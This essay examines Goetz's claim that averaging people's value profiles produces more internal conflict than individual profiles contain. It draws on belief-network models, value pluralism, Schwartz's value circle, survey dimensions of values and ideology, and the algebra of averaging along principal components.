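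His instability claim is true in the model, but the reason has little to do with averaging. If one value's strength changes and the others stay fixed, internal conflict changes linearly. The slope depends on the sum of the other values' strengths, each multiplied by that value's link to the one changing. If the sum is positive, conflict falls as the strength rises, all the way to 1. If it is negative, conflict falls as the strength drops, all the way to 0. If it is zero, changing the strength has no effect. So a value at half strength can never be at a strict minimum, where every small change would raise conflict.

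Goetz's two starting profiles also fail this stricter test. For the person with strengths of 0, 1 and 1, the sum for A is 1 − 1 = 0, so A can rise from 0 to 1 while the conflict stays at −1. All three values are then at 1, and C can fall to 0 without changing the conflict, which gives the other person's profile. Each person could therefore drift into the other's profile without experiencing more conflict on the way.

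The flatmates are a better example for his purpose. Any small change to Ana's profile or Ben's raises its conflict, so both are strict minima. In the averaged profile, lowering any of the four values reduces conflict. If the household gives up quiet first, conflict falls from 0.5 to 0.25, and early nights become harder to maintain because nothing else in the profile now supports them. If the household gives those up too, conflict falls to −0.25, and it falls further as music and late guests rise to full strength, leaving the household with exactly Ben's profile. If it had given up music first, it could have ended up with Ana's.

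The same reasoning applies to any moderate profile, whether it is an average or one person's own. Under Goetz's model, someone who rates most values at 6 or 7 out of 10 would drift towards 0 or 10 on many of them. Since people do give moderate answers, something outside the model must keep some values from drifting.

In *Networks of Beliefs*, Dalege, Galesic and Olsson (2024) measure dissonance with the same sum over pairs, but add a term for outside influences such as news, scientific findings and dramatic events. They distinguish potential dissonance, which is the misfit itself, from felt dissonance, which arises when people pay attention to it. In their model, people who pay close attention mostly change their beliefs in ways that reduce dissonance, while the beliefs of people who pay little attention change almost at random. A conflicted set of beliefs can therefore last if nobody thinks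 about it much. Close attention can also leave a network stuck in a local minimum, where no single change reduces dissonance although a larger rearrangement would.

A different kind of outside influence would reverse Goetz's conclusion. Suppose upbringing gives each person a natural level for every value, and moving away from it adds a penalty equal to the square of the distance. Take two values with a link of 1. Ana's natural levels are 0.3 and 0, and Ben's are 0 and 0.3. If each minimises conflict plus penalty, Ana settles at 0.4 and 0.2, and Ben at 0.2 and 0.4. Their average is 0.3 for both values, which is where a person with the average of their natural levels would settle. The average is stable here because the conditions for a resting point are linear equations, which averaging preserves.

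Some evidence suggests that people move towards lower conflict. Dalege and van der Does (2021), in *Using a Cognitive Network Model of Moral and Social Beliefs*, studied 979 Americans who had at least slight doubts about the safety of genetically modified food or childhood vaccines. Participants answered the same questions four times over about 30 days. The questions covered moral beliefs, such as whether the technology benefits children, and what participants thought doctors, scientists, friends and family believed. Midway through the study, most participants read a message about the scientific evidence for safety.

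Dalege and van der Does estimated the links from how answers varied together, after removing stable differences between people. They then calculated each person's conflict with a sum like Goetz's, except that beliefs ranged from −1 to 1. Converting Goetz's scale to theirs would multiply added conflict by four without changing its sign.

The more conflict people had before the message, the more they changed their moral beliefs, but the correlations were weak (0.12 for genetically modified food and 0.16 for vaccines), so differences in conflict accounted for less than 3 per cent of the variation in how much people changed. Conflict was about a third of a standard deviation lower after the message. On average across the two topics, 46 per cent of participants became more accepting and 42 per cent more sceptical, so conflict was related to the size of the change rather than its direction.

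The message may not have caused the fall in conflict. The analysis left out the control group, which read no message. Beliefs had also become more closely connected between the first two rounds of questions, before anyone had read anything. The calculated conflict matched reported discomfort only among people with neutral or favourable views. Dalege and van der Does suspect that the sceptics felt uneasy because scientists were running the survey. The study gives modest support to the idea that people reduce conflict among their beliefs about a specific issue. It did not test whether a group that adopted an averaged profile would abandon it.

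### Whether internal conflict is a defect

Even if averaging adds conflict, it may do no harm. One consequence of high conflict is that a profile gives weak guidance. Suppose a profile scores each plan by a weighted sum, with the strengths as weights, and that the plans' ratings under each value have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Then:

variance of the plans' scores = sum of squared strengths − 2 × internal conflict

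For Ana this is 2 + 2 = 4, so some plans for Friday evening score much better than others. For the averaged profile it is 1 − 1 = 0, so a silent evening scores the same as a party. The averaged profile cannot help the flatmates choose, but it is accurate, because with these links Ben loses exactly what Ana gains from any plan. If the values were less completely opposed, some plans would have more combined appeal, and the averaged profile would rank those highest.

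Several of Goetz's readers thought such conflict was only an ordinary trade-off. One said he likes large loaves of bread and low prices, which conflict because large loaves usually cost more. He asked whether he should resolve this by starting to prefer small loaves or expensive ones. Another reader suggested considering what purpose the preferences serve. Someone who wants large loaves so they can shop less often could buy six cheap loaves and freeze five.

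Goetz conceded that he had not been thinking of such cases. When preferences vary smoothly with features like size and price, he said, people can add them up and solve for the best option. He had in mind someone who tries to be both a soldier and a Christian who loves his enemies. Moral rules often take the form "X is always bad", and reasoning from several of them can loop without settling or lead to more than one answer.

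This reply weakens his case. His model contains only strengths that vary smoothly, so it fits the bread example better than the soldier example. Rules that allow no exceptions resemble the yes-or-no judgments behind the doctrinal paradox. The bread shopper's critic also suspected Goetz of retreating from simple cases, where his claim looked wrong, to cases too complicated to check.

Another reader objected that a utility function should represent what someone values, however hard that is to satisfy. If the aim were easy satisfaction, he could assign infinite utility to every state of the world. He argued that a group should look for the combined function that best represents its members, given their bargaining power, rather than the one with the fewest conflicts. The flatmates example supports this objection, because the profiles with the least conflict are Ana's and Ben's own. A household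 that simply minimised conflict would therefore ignore one of them entirely.

Goetz still saw reasons to care about conflict. Agents with many conflicting values are hard to build and debug, and they tend to waver between behaviours, although he added that designers have ways to manage this. He also suspected, though he knew of no proof, that more conflicted profiles draw more complicated boundaries between situations that call for different actions. People's boundaries may be about as complicated as their experience can support. A profile assembled from parts could make finer distinctions without any extra experience to support them, much as a statistical model can fit chance patterns in its data.

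He accepted that his preference for low conflict needed more justification. In his article he had already rejected the idea that more consistency is always better. He claimed only that a method is suspect if it consistently produces profiles with more conflict than natural ones, or consistently less. This is easier to defend than a demand to minimise conflict, but it assumes that natural profiles have roughly the right amount.

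One reader pointed out that a paperclip maximiser, a hypothetical machine that wants only to make as many paper clips as possible, has highly consistent values, though hardly anyone would want to live under them. In Goetz's formula, a profile with a single value has no conflict because it has no pairs of values. The reader wanted any measure of quality to include agreement with his own values. Goetz replied that this would only assert those values, not measure anything. That may be fair, but a low conflict figure is still little evidence that a profile is good.

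Goetz also rejected avoiding risk as a reason to choose the averaged profile. Picking a member at random gives less conflict on average but might select an unusually conflicted person, and he thought averaging to prevent that was too cautious. For the flatmates, averaging doesn't even protect against a bad pick, because the averaged profile has more conflict than the most conflicted member's profile.

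### Conflict as a sign of adequate values

Averaging may even correct one-sidedness in the sources. One reader gave the example of abortion. One camp believes that abortion does a terrible wrong to the unborn child and that a ban would be a minor hardship for women. The other believes that abortion does little wrong and that a ban would be a major hardship. Each view is coherent because almost every consideration in it supports the same conclusion. In the averaged profile, abortion is a fairly serious wrong and a ban is a fairly serious hardship.

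The averaged profile contains more conflict than the camps' own profiles, but bias may be what made the camps so coherent. People who dislike a policy tend to believe that it does little good as well as much harm, and groups of like-minded people often become more extreme. If bias is responsible, a person's values fit together partly because the person ignores inconvenient considerations, and undoing that part of the fit could be an improvement. However, the example mixes values with facts. Research can partly establish how much hardship a ban causes, and it would be a better guide to this than an average of two camps' opinions.

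The philosopher Isaiah Berlin gave a more general reason to accept conflict. *The Pursuit of the Ideal* argues that values can clash within one person without some being true and others false. Someone may regard both strict justice and mercy as ultimate values and face a case that allows only one. Bernard Williams, in *Conflicts of values* (1981), credits Berlin with the insight that nobody can conceive of removing all such conflicts without losing something of value. This position is known as value pluralism.

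Queloz (2023), in *The Dworkin–Williams debate*, explains that Williams thought the conflict between liberty and equality was more typical of a single person "equipped with a more generous range of human values" than of a fight between two single-minded camps. On this view, each camp has little internal conflict because it has left something out. An averaged profile that gives weight to both values may resemble a thoughtful person's values more than either camp's profile does.

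The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin thought that people could avoid much of this conflict by understanding their values better. If liberty means freedom to do whatever one wants, it clashes with equality. Dworkin proposed that liberty covers only the freedom that a government would do wrong to restrict. Under this definition, a tax that makes people more equal reduces their freedom but not their liberty, provided they had no right to keep the money. In terms of Goetz's model, redefining liberty changes the link and leaves the strengths alone. Dworkin also put the burden of proof on pluralists to show that the definitions that produce conflict are the best ones.

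Williams's answer matters for any method that tries to reduce conflict in a group profile. As Queloz reconstructs it, people on the losing side of a political decision need a way to say that it has reduced their liberty, even if the decision was right. The winners need to be able to acknowledge that loss if they want the losers to accept the result. A group profile can't record the loss if someone has redefined the values so that they no longer conflict.

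Pluralism shows that internal conflict is not always a fault, but that doesn't mean averaging produces the right amount of it. A person who values both justice and mercy has usually had to weigh them in real cases and can explain a decision. The weights in an average depend instead on how many people belong to each camp and how strongly they answered the survey, so they may describe a balance that no one has tried to live by.

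### Why averaging works better for facts than for ends

Goetz's conclusion seems to clash with a common finding in machine learning. Ensemble methods combine the predictions of several models, often by averaging them, and frequently do better than the individual models. A simple identity explains much of their success when the predictions are numbers:

squared error of the average = mean squared error of the estimates − variance of the estimates

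Suppose a tree is 12 metres tall and three people guess 8, 10 and 15. Their squared errors are 16, 4 and 9, with a mean of about 9.7. The average guess is 11, and its squared error is 1, which equals that mean minus the variance of the guesses (about 8.7). The error is smaller because errors in opposite directions partly cancel out. The squared error of the average guess is never larger than the mean squared error of the individual guesses, but it can be larger than that of the best guess. If the tree had been 10 metres tall, the guess of 10 would have been exactly right and the average would have been off by 1 metre.

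Disagreement always helps in this formula because a variance cannot be negative, but in the formula for added conflict it can help or harm, depending on the signs of the links and covariances.

Voting can work in a similar way. The Condorcet jury theorem applies to questions with two possible answers, one of which is correct. If voters err independently and each has the same better-than-even chance of being right, a majority is more likely to be right than a single voter and becomes more reliable as the group grows. If each voter has a 60 per cent chance of being right, the majority in a group of three is right 64.8 per cent of the time, and the majority in a group of 101 is right about 98 per cent of the time.

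Goetz attributes the difference to the models in an ensemble all having the same goal. Their designers trained them on the same standard of good and bad decisions, so combining them is like asking many people with identical values to vote on how to achieve something. People with different values do not share a standard by which one of them could be mistaken. If Ana wants a holiday by the sea and Ben wants one in the mountains, neither has made an error that the other's preference could cancel.

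Averaging can still improve an estimate of what one person values. If five friends each guess how much Ana cares about quiet, the average is likely to be closer to the truth than a typical guess. Averaging Ana's profile with Ben's is different because the profiles describe two people, and the average may match neither.

Someone who believes in moral truths could reply that each person's values are an imperfect estimate of those truths, like a guess about the tree. The identity would then apply, and the averaged values would be closer to the truth than individual people's values are on average. They could still be far off if most people erred in the same direction. The jury theorem also requires people to be right more often than not and to make their mistakes independently. Independence is doubtful among people who learned their values from the same parents, schools and religions. Goetz observes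 that only a minority of people across human history have believed slavery is wrong. If each voter has only a 40 per cent chance of being right, a majority vote among three is right 35.2 per cent of the time, and larger groups do worse.

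## Do people's values fall along a few dimensions?

Goetz made an exception for latent values that are independent. The exception matters only if the many things people say they value reflect a smaller number of underlying dimensions. Psychologists and political scientists have been looking for such dimensions in survey answers for decades.

### Schwartz's circle

In 1992 Schwartz proposed that ten basic values form a circle, with each value blending into the next. People can often pursue neighbouring values with the same action, as when someone takes up skydiving for both pleasure and excitement. Values on opposite sides usually conflict. For example, a person who seeks excitement has to give up some safety.

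| Group | Values, in order around the circle | Opposite group |
|---|---|---|
| Self-enhancement | power, achievement | self-transcendence |
| Openness to change | hedonism, stimulation, self-direction | conservation |
| Self-transcendence | universalism, benevolence | self-enhancement |
| Conservation | tradition, conformity, security | openness to change |

The four groups form two axes of the circle, one from openness to conservation and the other from self-enhancement to self-transcendence. The theory fixes the order of the values but not the axes, so researchers can also draw them differently, for instance from personal to social concerns. Schwartz and colleagues later divided the same circle into nineteen narrower values. They split security, for example, into personal safety and the stability of society, and added humility and "face", the wish to avoid humiliation.

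*Measuring the Refined Theory of Individual Values in 49 Cultural Groups* (Schwartz and Cieciuch, 2021) tested the nineteen values with answers from 53,472 people. Each participant read 57 one-sentence descriptions of other people, three for each value, and rated from 1 to 6 how similar the person described was to them. Schwartz and Cieciuch then calculated how strongly each pair of values correlated and used multidimensional scaling, which places strongly correlated values close together on a flat map. When they pooled the data from all groups, the nineteen values appeared in exactly the predicted order.

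They also made a map for each group, rotated it to match the pooled map as closely as possible, and scored the similarity on each axis, with 1 as a perfect match. All 49 groups scored above 0.90 on the first axis. On the second, 40 did, and three (Ecuador, Ghana and the Philippines) scored below 0.85. *The Theory of Individual Values in the Chinese Population* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), a separate Chinese study of 9,590 people aged 11 to 60, found that the questionnaire measured the nineteen values and the four groups of values consistently.

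The circle is therefore one of the better-replicated findings about values, although most of the 49 samples were convenience samples and some of the finer distinctions are weak. The three humility items correlated only weakly with one another, with an average reliability of 0.47 on a scale where 1 is perfect. In less developed countries, people distinguished less clearly between achievement, wealth and control over others. Schwartz and Cieciuch suspect that fine distinctions between kinds of self-interest matter less where life is precarious.

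The questionnaire also failed a test that researchers require before comparing average scores between groups. Two people from different countries may both answer 5 but hold the value with different strength. This has little effect on the circle, which depends on correlations, but it is a serious problem for averaging profiles across countries.

### Why researchers centre each person's scores

Some people rate nearly everything as important. Suppose Ana rates security, freedom and tradition 6, 5 and 4, while Ben rates them 3, 2 and 1. Value researchers usually subtract each person's mean rating from their individual ratings, a step called centring. Both profiles then become 1, 0 and −1. Schwartz defends centring by arguing that behaviour depends on trade-offs between values, so researchers should measure how important each value is relative to the person's other values.

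Centring removes large differences between people. *Should ratings of the importance of personal values be centered?* (Borg and Bardi, 2016) compared raw and centred ratings in six samples, the largest with 54,673 people in 29 European countries. In the raw ratings, between 76 and 100 per cent of the correlations among the ten values were positive, so even opposite values tended to rise together. The first principal component accounted for between 27 and 46 per cent of the variation, and people's scores on it correlated at 0.98 or more with their mean rating. The first component of raw ratings therefore mainly measures how highly each person rates everything.

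Centring the ratings made the values fit a perfect circle better in all six samples. In the European sample, the misfit fell from 0.101 to 0.045. But when the scaling could place the values anywhere, centring made the fit slightly worse in every sample.

Borg and Bardi doubt that a person's mean rating reflects only a habit of answering. Europeans who rated all the values highly were more likely to report a sense of direction in life (a correlation of 0.22) and to feel positive about themselves (0.24). Borg and Bardi suggest that such people are more "value-guided" in general. But the correlations are modest, and a habit of giving favourable answers could also produce them by raising people's ratings of both the values and themselves.

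A group gets the same mean profile whether it centres its members' ratings before or after averaging, because both steps are linear. But a group that uses only centred profiles treats Ana and Ben as identical, even if Ana really cares twice as much about everything. Centring also creates some negative correlation between values, because each person's centred scores add up to zero, so a high score on one value forces lower scores on others. With ten equally variable values, the average correlation after centring must be −1/9, whatever people believe.

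### How much the two axes leave out

A flat map of correlations can look clear even if two numbers per person miss much of what distinguishes people. A rough calculation from Borg and Bardi's European figures shows how much. The highest raw correlation between two of the ten values was 0.57 and the lowest was −0.04. If the values are evenly spaced around the circle, neighbours have the highest correlation and opposites the lowest, a simple formula fits these figures:

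correlation between two values = 0.30 + 0.34 × cosine of the angle between them

The formula predicts an average correlation of 0.26 and a first component that captures 33 per cent of the variation. The reported figures are 0.27 and 34 per cent, so the formula is a reasonable approximation.

Under this formula, the two axes explain about 41 per cent of the variation in people's ratings of the ten values. The general tendency to rate values highly explains 33 per cent, and neither explains the remaining 26 per cent. If we set aside the general tendency, as centring does, the axes explain about 62 per cent of what is left. So two people with the same position on both axes can still have noticeably different priorities, although part of the difference will be measurement error.

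Other methods suggest more than two dimensions. The German sociologist Helmut Klages described values using three largely independent dimensions: security and convention, creativity and engagement, and hedonism and materialism. A person can score high on all three. Klages called such people "active realists" and considered them an important discovery. In Schwartz's circle, by contrast, nobody can give top priority to values on every side.

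*Do the PVQ and the IRVS scales for personal values support Schwartz's value circle…?* (Borg, Hermann and colleagues, 2019) compared the two models using the answers of 3,272 Mannheim residents to both Schwartz's questionnaire and one from Klages's tradition. Three components extracted from the answers to Schwartz's questionnaire matched Klages's three dimensions. But the usual statistical criteria indicated four or five components, and the four-component solution matched Schwartz's four groups. In the other questionnaire, the two items on religion formed a separate component.

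Both sets of answers also fitted the circle well, and Borg and colleagues prefer it because it can accommodate new values, whereas factor analysis tends to add a dimension for each new topic. Religion was again the exception, with by far the worst fit, although its position near tradition made sense. Anyone combining profiles along value dimensions would have to choose between two, three, four and five dimensions, and the choice would partly reflect which questions the survey asked.

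### Differences between countries and between individuals

The best-known map of the world's values, by the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel, who worked with the World Values Survey, also places countries on two axes. One axis runs from traditional to secular-rational values and reflects answers about topics such as the importance of God, obedience in children and national pride. The other runs from survival to self-expression values and reflects trust in other people, happiness, acceptance of homosexuality and willingness to sign petitions.

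Inglehart and Baker (2000), in *Modernization, Cultural Change, and the Persistence of Traditional Values*, applied factor analysis to ten such items from 65 societies. The two dimensions explained about 70 per cent of the variation between national averages but only about 39 per cent of the variation between individuals.

In an invented example of how this can happen, four people in each of two countries rate the importance of faith and of obedience from 1 to 5.

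| | Ratings of faith and obedience | National averages |
|---|---|---|
| Country A | (1, 1), (1, 3), (3, 1), (3, 3) | (2, 2) |
| Country B | (3, 3), (3, 5), (5, 3), (5, 5) | (4, 4) |

The national averages lie on a single line, so one number per country describes them perfectly. Within each country, people's ratings of faith are unrelated to their ratings of obedience. The sum of the two ratings captures all of the variation between the national averages, 75 per cent of the variation among the eight people, and only half of the variation within either country.

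A dimension that separates countries may therefore be of little use to a town combining its residents' values, because the residents mostly share a national culture and differ in other ways. The same dimensions also may not exist everywhere. Alemán and Woods (2016), in *Value Orientations From the World Values Survey*, found that the survey items formed the intended dimensions mainly in a small number of advanced democracies.

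### Political opinions on a single scale

People often summarise political views with a single word such as "liberal" or "conservative", which works best when opinions on different issues tend to go together. Philip Converse's *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964) compared the opinions of candidates for the United States Congress in 1958 with those of ordinary citizens. On a scale where 1 is a perfect association, opinions on pairs of domestic issues had an average association of 0.53 among the candidates and 0.23 among the public. Between domestic and foreign issues, the averages were 0.25 and 0.11. Knowing a citizen's view on one issue therefore gave little help in predicting their view on another.

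Some of this weakness comes from noise in how people answer individual questions. If half the variation in each of two answers is noise, a true correlation of 0.6 appears as 0.3. Ansolabehere, Rodden and Snyder (*The Strength of Issues*, 2008) reduced the noise by averaging many questions about the same topic, and found that people's opinions were much more stable and coherent than single questions suggested. Converse's figures therefore understate how well a few dimensions describe the public. They also do not explain why a given person falls in the middle of a scale.

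Suppose a survey scores four issues from −3 (far left) to 3 (far right). Ana answers 0 every time, and Ben answers 3, −3, 3 and −3. Both average 0, even though Ben takes an extreme position on every issue. David Broockman argues in *Approaches to Studying Policy Representation* (2016) that the usual ideology scores measure how consistently people side with the left or the right, not how moderate their views are. When he offered people seven policies on each issue, many of those with scores near the middle chose extreme policies from both sides.

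*Moderates* (Fowler, Hill and colleagues, 2023) estimates how common each kind of moderate is among Americans. A genuine centrist should accept mild proposals from both sides and reject more extreme ones, whereas someone with idiosyncratic views might accept a far-left proposal and reject a mild one. The paper's statistical model sorts people by these patterns into those whose answers fit a single left-right dimension, those with idiosyncratic views that do not fit it, and those who answer more or less at random. Nearly three-quarters fitted the single dimension, and about a fifth had idiosyncratic views. Many of the people in the middle were genuine centrists.

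The two findings conflict less than they seem to. Fowler and colleagues relied largely on questions that ask whether people support or oppose a proposal. Answers to such questions cannot show that someone wants a policy more extreme than any on the list, whereas Broockman offered a wider range of options that could. A left-right score seems to describe most Americans reasonably well, but for people like Ben, it replaces several strong opinions with a moderate one they do not hold, even before their views are averaged with anyone else's.

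### Do real profiles conflict less than shuffled ones?

Goetz's premise is that a person's values fit together better than values drawn at random from different people. This means that the sum of links times covariances is positive. Schwartz's circle offers some support, because values that the theory treats as compatible tend to go together once researchers centre the ratings.

The tendency to rate everything highly weakens Goetz's argument, because people who hold one value strongly then tend to hold the opposite value more strongly too. To compare the two effects, suppose the link between two values is the cosine of the angle between them, which is −1 for opposites and 0 for values a quarter-turn apart. With each value measured in standard deviations, the circular pattern adds 20 × 0.34, or about 6.7, to the sum over all pairs, and the general tendency subtracts 5 × 0.30, or about 1.5.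 The added conflict is about 5.3, and it would stay positive unless the 0.34 fell below about 0.07.

This calculation supports Goetz's premise but does not establish it, because the links come from a theory about which motives are compatible. When people sort values by similarity of meaning, the resulting arrangement closely resembles Schwartz's, so the circle does not depend entirely on who holds which values. But values with similar meanings can still imply different actions in a particular household or parliament.

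Research on belief networks seems a natural place to look for better evidence. *The Attitudinal Entropy (AE) Framework as a General Theory of Individual Attitudes* (Dalege, Borsboom and colleagues, 2018) treats a person's attitude as a network of feelings and beliefs and calculates the network's energy with a formula from the physics of magnets. As in Goetz's measure, the energy is lower when positively linked beliefs agree. The model also assumes that low-energy combinations are more common, and researchers who apply it usually estimate the links from the combinations that people report.

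Such a network is therefore unsuitable for testing Goetz's premise, for the same reason as links taken from survey correlations. If a fitted network reproduces the averages and covariances in the data, multiplying each link by its covariance and adding the results gives a sum that cannot be negative. This sum measures how far the fitted pattern of answers differs from one in which every belief varies independently. Estimating the links from half the sample and testing them on the other half would not help, because both halves have nearly the same covariances. The study of genetically modified food and vaccines did not compare real profiles with shuffled ones.

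A proper test would begin by estimating the links, much as Goetz suggested. Researchers could list a few hundred realistic decisions and have judges who know nothing about the survey answers mark which option each value favours. The researchers would then calculate the internal conflict of every real profile in a separate survey.

Next they would shuffle each column of the survey separately. Ana's rating of security might go to Ben and her rating of freedom to Cleo, so each value would keep the same set of ratings, but each profile would mix ratings from different people. They would repeat this thousands of times, and could then compare the average conflict of the real profiles with that of the shuffled ones.

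How the researchers shuffled the ratings would affect the answer. If they exchanged ratings between countries, real profiles might look coherent just because each country has its own culture, so they should also shuffle within countries. They would have to report results for both raw and centred ratings, since the general tendency to rate values highly counts against Goetz in the raw ratings, and centring removes it. If they centred the ratings before shuffling, they would need to centre them again afterwards, because a profile assembled from several people's centred scores no longer adds up to zero.

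### Two explanations for the same data

Even a clear set of dimensions would not show that people have deep values underneath their stated ones. Suppose 40 per cent of people hold both of two values, 40 per cent hold neither, and 10 per cent hold each one alone. The values could be directly linked, so that holding either one makes people four times as likely to hold the other as not to. Or people might belong to two hidden groups of equal size, with about an 89 per cent chance of holding each value in one group and an 11 per cent chance in the other. If the values are unrelated within each group, this produces the same percentages. A survey of these two values at a single time could not distinguish between these explanations.

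Marsman, Borsboom and colleagues (2018) prove a general version of this in *An Introduction to Network Psychometrics*. They consider networks of yes-or-no answers, which we can code as 1 and −1. If every pair of answers has the same positive link, the probability of a profile depends on the exponential of the squared sum of its answers. A mathematical identity turns this square into an average over a hidden variable:

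e^(s²/2) = average of e^(s × z), where z has a standard normal distribution

Here s is the sum of the answers times a constant that depends on the strength of the links. For any fixed z, the right-hand side splits into a separate factor for each answer, so the answers are independent. A model with z as its latent dimension gives exactly the same probabilities as the network. If the links follow a more complicated pattern, the equivalent model needs more latent dimensions.

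The explanations predict different results when an intervention changes one value. Suppose people who respect rules also tend to respect customs, and a campaign persuades some of them to care more about rules. If the two values are directly linked, their respect for customs should also rise. If both values only reflect a general respect for convention, and the campaign has not changed that, their respect for customs should stay the same.

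Goetz hoped that a thorough factor analysis might identify independent deep values. Factor analysis can find dimensions that summarise people's answers well, and an analyst can choose axes that make those dimensions uncorrelated. But a good fit is equally compatible with a network of surface values that support and oppose one another, which is how Goetz described values when arguing against averaging.

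### Grouping people instead of values

Researchers can also look for structure by grouping people with similar views. Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025) did this in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, using profiles written in ordinary language. They gave a language model some of a person's past ratings, such as whether chatbot conversations were toxic, and asked it to describe the values behind them. A second model used the description to predict the person's other ratings.

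Sorensen and colleagues found that, across four large datasets, the written profiles improved these predictions at least 70 per cent as much as showing the second model the person's past ratings directly. The profiles also predicted ratings better than people's full demographic details did, except in a survey of American political opinions.

To form groups, the researchers took 100 of the written profiles and calculated how well each predicted every person's ratings. They then searched for a small set of profiles that would minimise the total error when each person was assigned the best-fitting one. In the toxicity dataset, with 160 raters, two profiles kept 60 per cent of the improvement. In the political survey, with about 10,000 respondents, two kept 51 per cent. With eight profiles, predictions in both datasets were about as good as when each person had their own.

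These percentages refer to the improvement in prediction from using a person's past ratings, which may be much less than all the variation between people. They also do not show that people fall into two separate camps. Even if people vary along one bell-shaped dimension with no gap in the middle, splitting them at the average and giving everyone the mean of their half captures 64 per cent of the variance. The two toxicity profiles look like such a split, since one describes a high tolerance for offensive language and the other a strong reaction to it. This matters for proposals to give each group its own agreement, because people near the dividing line may have more in common with each other than with the rest of their own group.

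In the political survey, one of the two groups was almost entirely conservative and the other mostly liberal. The toxicity groups did not divide by demographics, so a panel balanced by age and country could still draw most of its members from one group.

Grouping worked less well on the other two large datasets. One contains judgments about hate speech, in which raters objected to different things, such as profanity or stereotypes. The other, ValuePrism, contains moral judgments, and Sorensen and colleagues treated each of its roughly 4,500 values, rights and duties as a separate rater. The ValuePrism results therefore show that thousands of distinct values are hard to sort into a few types, but not whether people are.

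A person may also belong to different groups on different questions. *Labels have Human Values* (Parappan and Henao, 2026) groups individual judgments by the reasons given for them. If someone objects to one message out of concern for fairness and to another out of respect for authority, the two judgments can go in different groups. A single judgment can also belong to several groups. This suits people like Ben, who has strong opinions in both directions, but it does not explain how to combine his judgments into one profile, let alone how to build one for his town.

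## Does averaging along latent dimensions change the result?

Goetz said his argument against averaging does not apply to latent values that are truly independent and uncorrelated. He warned that an analyst who tries enough combinations will find some that look independent by chance, and said he would not be impressed by a method guaranteed to produce independent-looking values. Principal component analysis is such a method, because it returns uncorrelated components for any data. Goetz expected it to greatly reduce the conflict added by averaging, but not to remove it.

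In *Ethics is not geometry*, Goetz had made independence part of the definition of a true value, but this does not show that anyone has such values. He also did not work out what happens to a group's profile when we average along them, though the algebra is short.

### The same average in new coordinates

In the earlier invented survey, four people rated obeying rules and keeping customs, and the sum of the two answers accounted for 90 per cent of the variation. Suppose an analyst keeps only that sum, averages it, and converts the average back into the two surface values.

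| | Rules, customs | Sum, compared with the average sum of 6 | Ratings rebuilt from the sum alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 1, 2 | −3 | 1.5, 1.5 |
| Person 2 | 2, 1 | −3 | 1.5, 1.5 |
| Person 3 | 4, 5 | +3 | 4.5, 4.5 |
| Person 4 | 5, 4 | +3 | 4.5, 4.5 |
| Average | 3, 3 | 0 | 3, 3 |

The rebuilt ratings no longer distinguish person 1 from person 2, but their average is the same as before.

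This happens with any number of values and components. Jolliffe and Cadima (2016), in *Principal component analysis*, describe the usual convention, in which the analyst first subtracts the group's mean from every value and then forms weighted sums of what is left. (Value researchers' centring is different, because it subtracts each person's own mean.) The weights in these sums are called loadings. The course notes *4.2 PCA* prove that people's scores on every component average zero. To rebuild a profile, the analyst starts from the group mean and adds each score multiplied by its loadings. For the average member, this gives:

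rebuilt average = group mean + (0 × loadings of component 1) + (0 × loadings of component 2) + … = group mean

Dropping components doesn't change the group's average profile, because the group's average score on each component is already zero. Factor analysis gives the same result, since the usual estimates of factor scores are also weighted sums of centred answers. The group therefore still gets the plain average, with the same internal conflict, constraint violations and distance from each member.

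Averaging along latent dimensions is guaranteed to give the same result as averaging the profiles directly only if every step is linear. Averaging logarithms produced the geometric mean, which is a different profile from the ordinary average. Taking a median or a vote on each dimension can also change the result.

The result also depends on taking the components from the group itself. Suppose the four people in the table represent a nation, and a village in it averages 5 for rules and 3 for customs. The village's sum is 2 above the national average, so rebuilding from the sum gives 4 and 4. This loses the villagers' preference for rules over customs, because the national dimension doesn't capture differences between the two. Here the method does change the average, by moving it towards a national pattern, but there is no general reason to expect the new profile to conflict less or suit the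 villagers better.

### Where the added conflict goes

Goetz's example with values A, B and C shows the same thing. One person has strengths of 0, 1 and 1, and the other has 1, 1 and 0. They differ only on A and C, so the only component is A against C, with one person at each end. The midpoint translates back to strengths of 0.5, 1 and 0.5. Its conflict is −0.75, while each person's is −1.

A defender of latent dimensions could reply that this translation is the mistake. If the dimensions are the real values, we should calculate conflict between dimensions and ignore A and C. The conflict added by averaging is the sum, over pairs of dimensions, of their link times their covariance. Uncorrelated dimensions have zero covariance, so the sum is zero whatever the links are, and the group's conflict equals the members' mean. Goetz's exception is correct in this sense.

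The missing 0.25 has not gone away, though. Let t be a person's position on the dimension, from −1 at C's end to 1 at A's end. Then A has strength (1 + t)/2, C has strength (1 − t)/2 and B stays at 1. Goetz's formula becomes:

internal conflict = −1 + (1 − t²)/4

Both members have t² = 1 and a conflict of −1. At their midpoint, t is 0 and the conflict is −0.75. A sum over pairs of different dimensions leaves out this 0.25 difference because it lies within a single dimension.

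We can divide the added conflict of any group in this way. If we keep all the components and scale each one's loadings so that their squares add up to 1, substituting the scores into Goetz's formula gives:

added conflict = sum over dimensions of (variance of scores × sum over pairs of surface values of link × loading × loading)

For A against C, the scores have a variance of 0.5, the link is −1 and the loadings are about 0.71 and −0.71, which multiply to 0.25. The flatmates also differ along only one dimension, which runs from quiet and early nights to music and late guests. Their scores on it have a variance of 1, and each of the six pairs contributes 0.25, so all of their added conflict of 1.5 lies within that dimension.

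The added conflict for Schwartz's ten values, about 5.3 in the earlier estimate, can be divided the same way. The two main axes of the circle contribute 8.24, the general tendency to rate everything highly subtracts 1.68, and the remaining components subtract 1.26.

An analyst who keeps only the two axes therefore keeps the part of people's profiles where averaging adds conflict and drops the parts where averaging reduces conflict. The averaged profile stays the same, but the members look more coherent than they are because the analyst has removed the variation that did not fit the circle. The added conflict rises from 5.3 to 8.2 when measured on the ten surface values, but it is zero when measured between the two axes.

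### When a middle position makes sense

Leaving out the conflict within a dimension is sometimes right. For example, merging separate entries for "quiet" and "peace" removes the extra conflict created only by how the list was worded.

Opposed values can also have a sensible midpoint. Suppose Ana wants a tax rate of 20 per cent and Ben wants 40. A survey that asks about low taxes and generous public services will record them as holding opposite values, and averaging their answers will give a profile with both values at half strength. On a dimension of tax rates, the average is 30 per cent. A government can set that rate, and many people might want it for its own sake.

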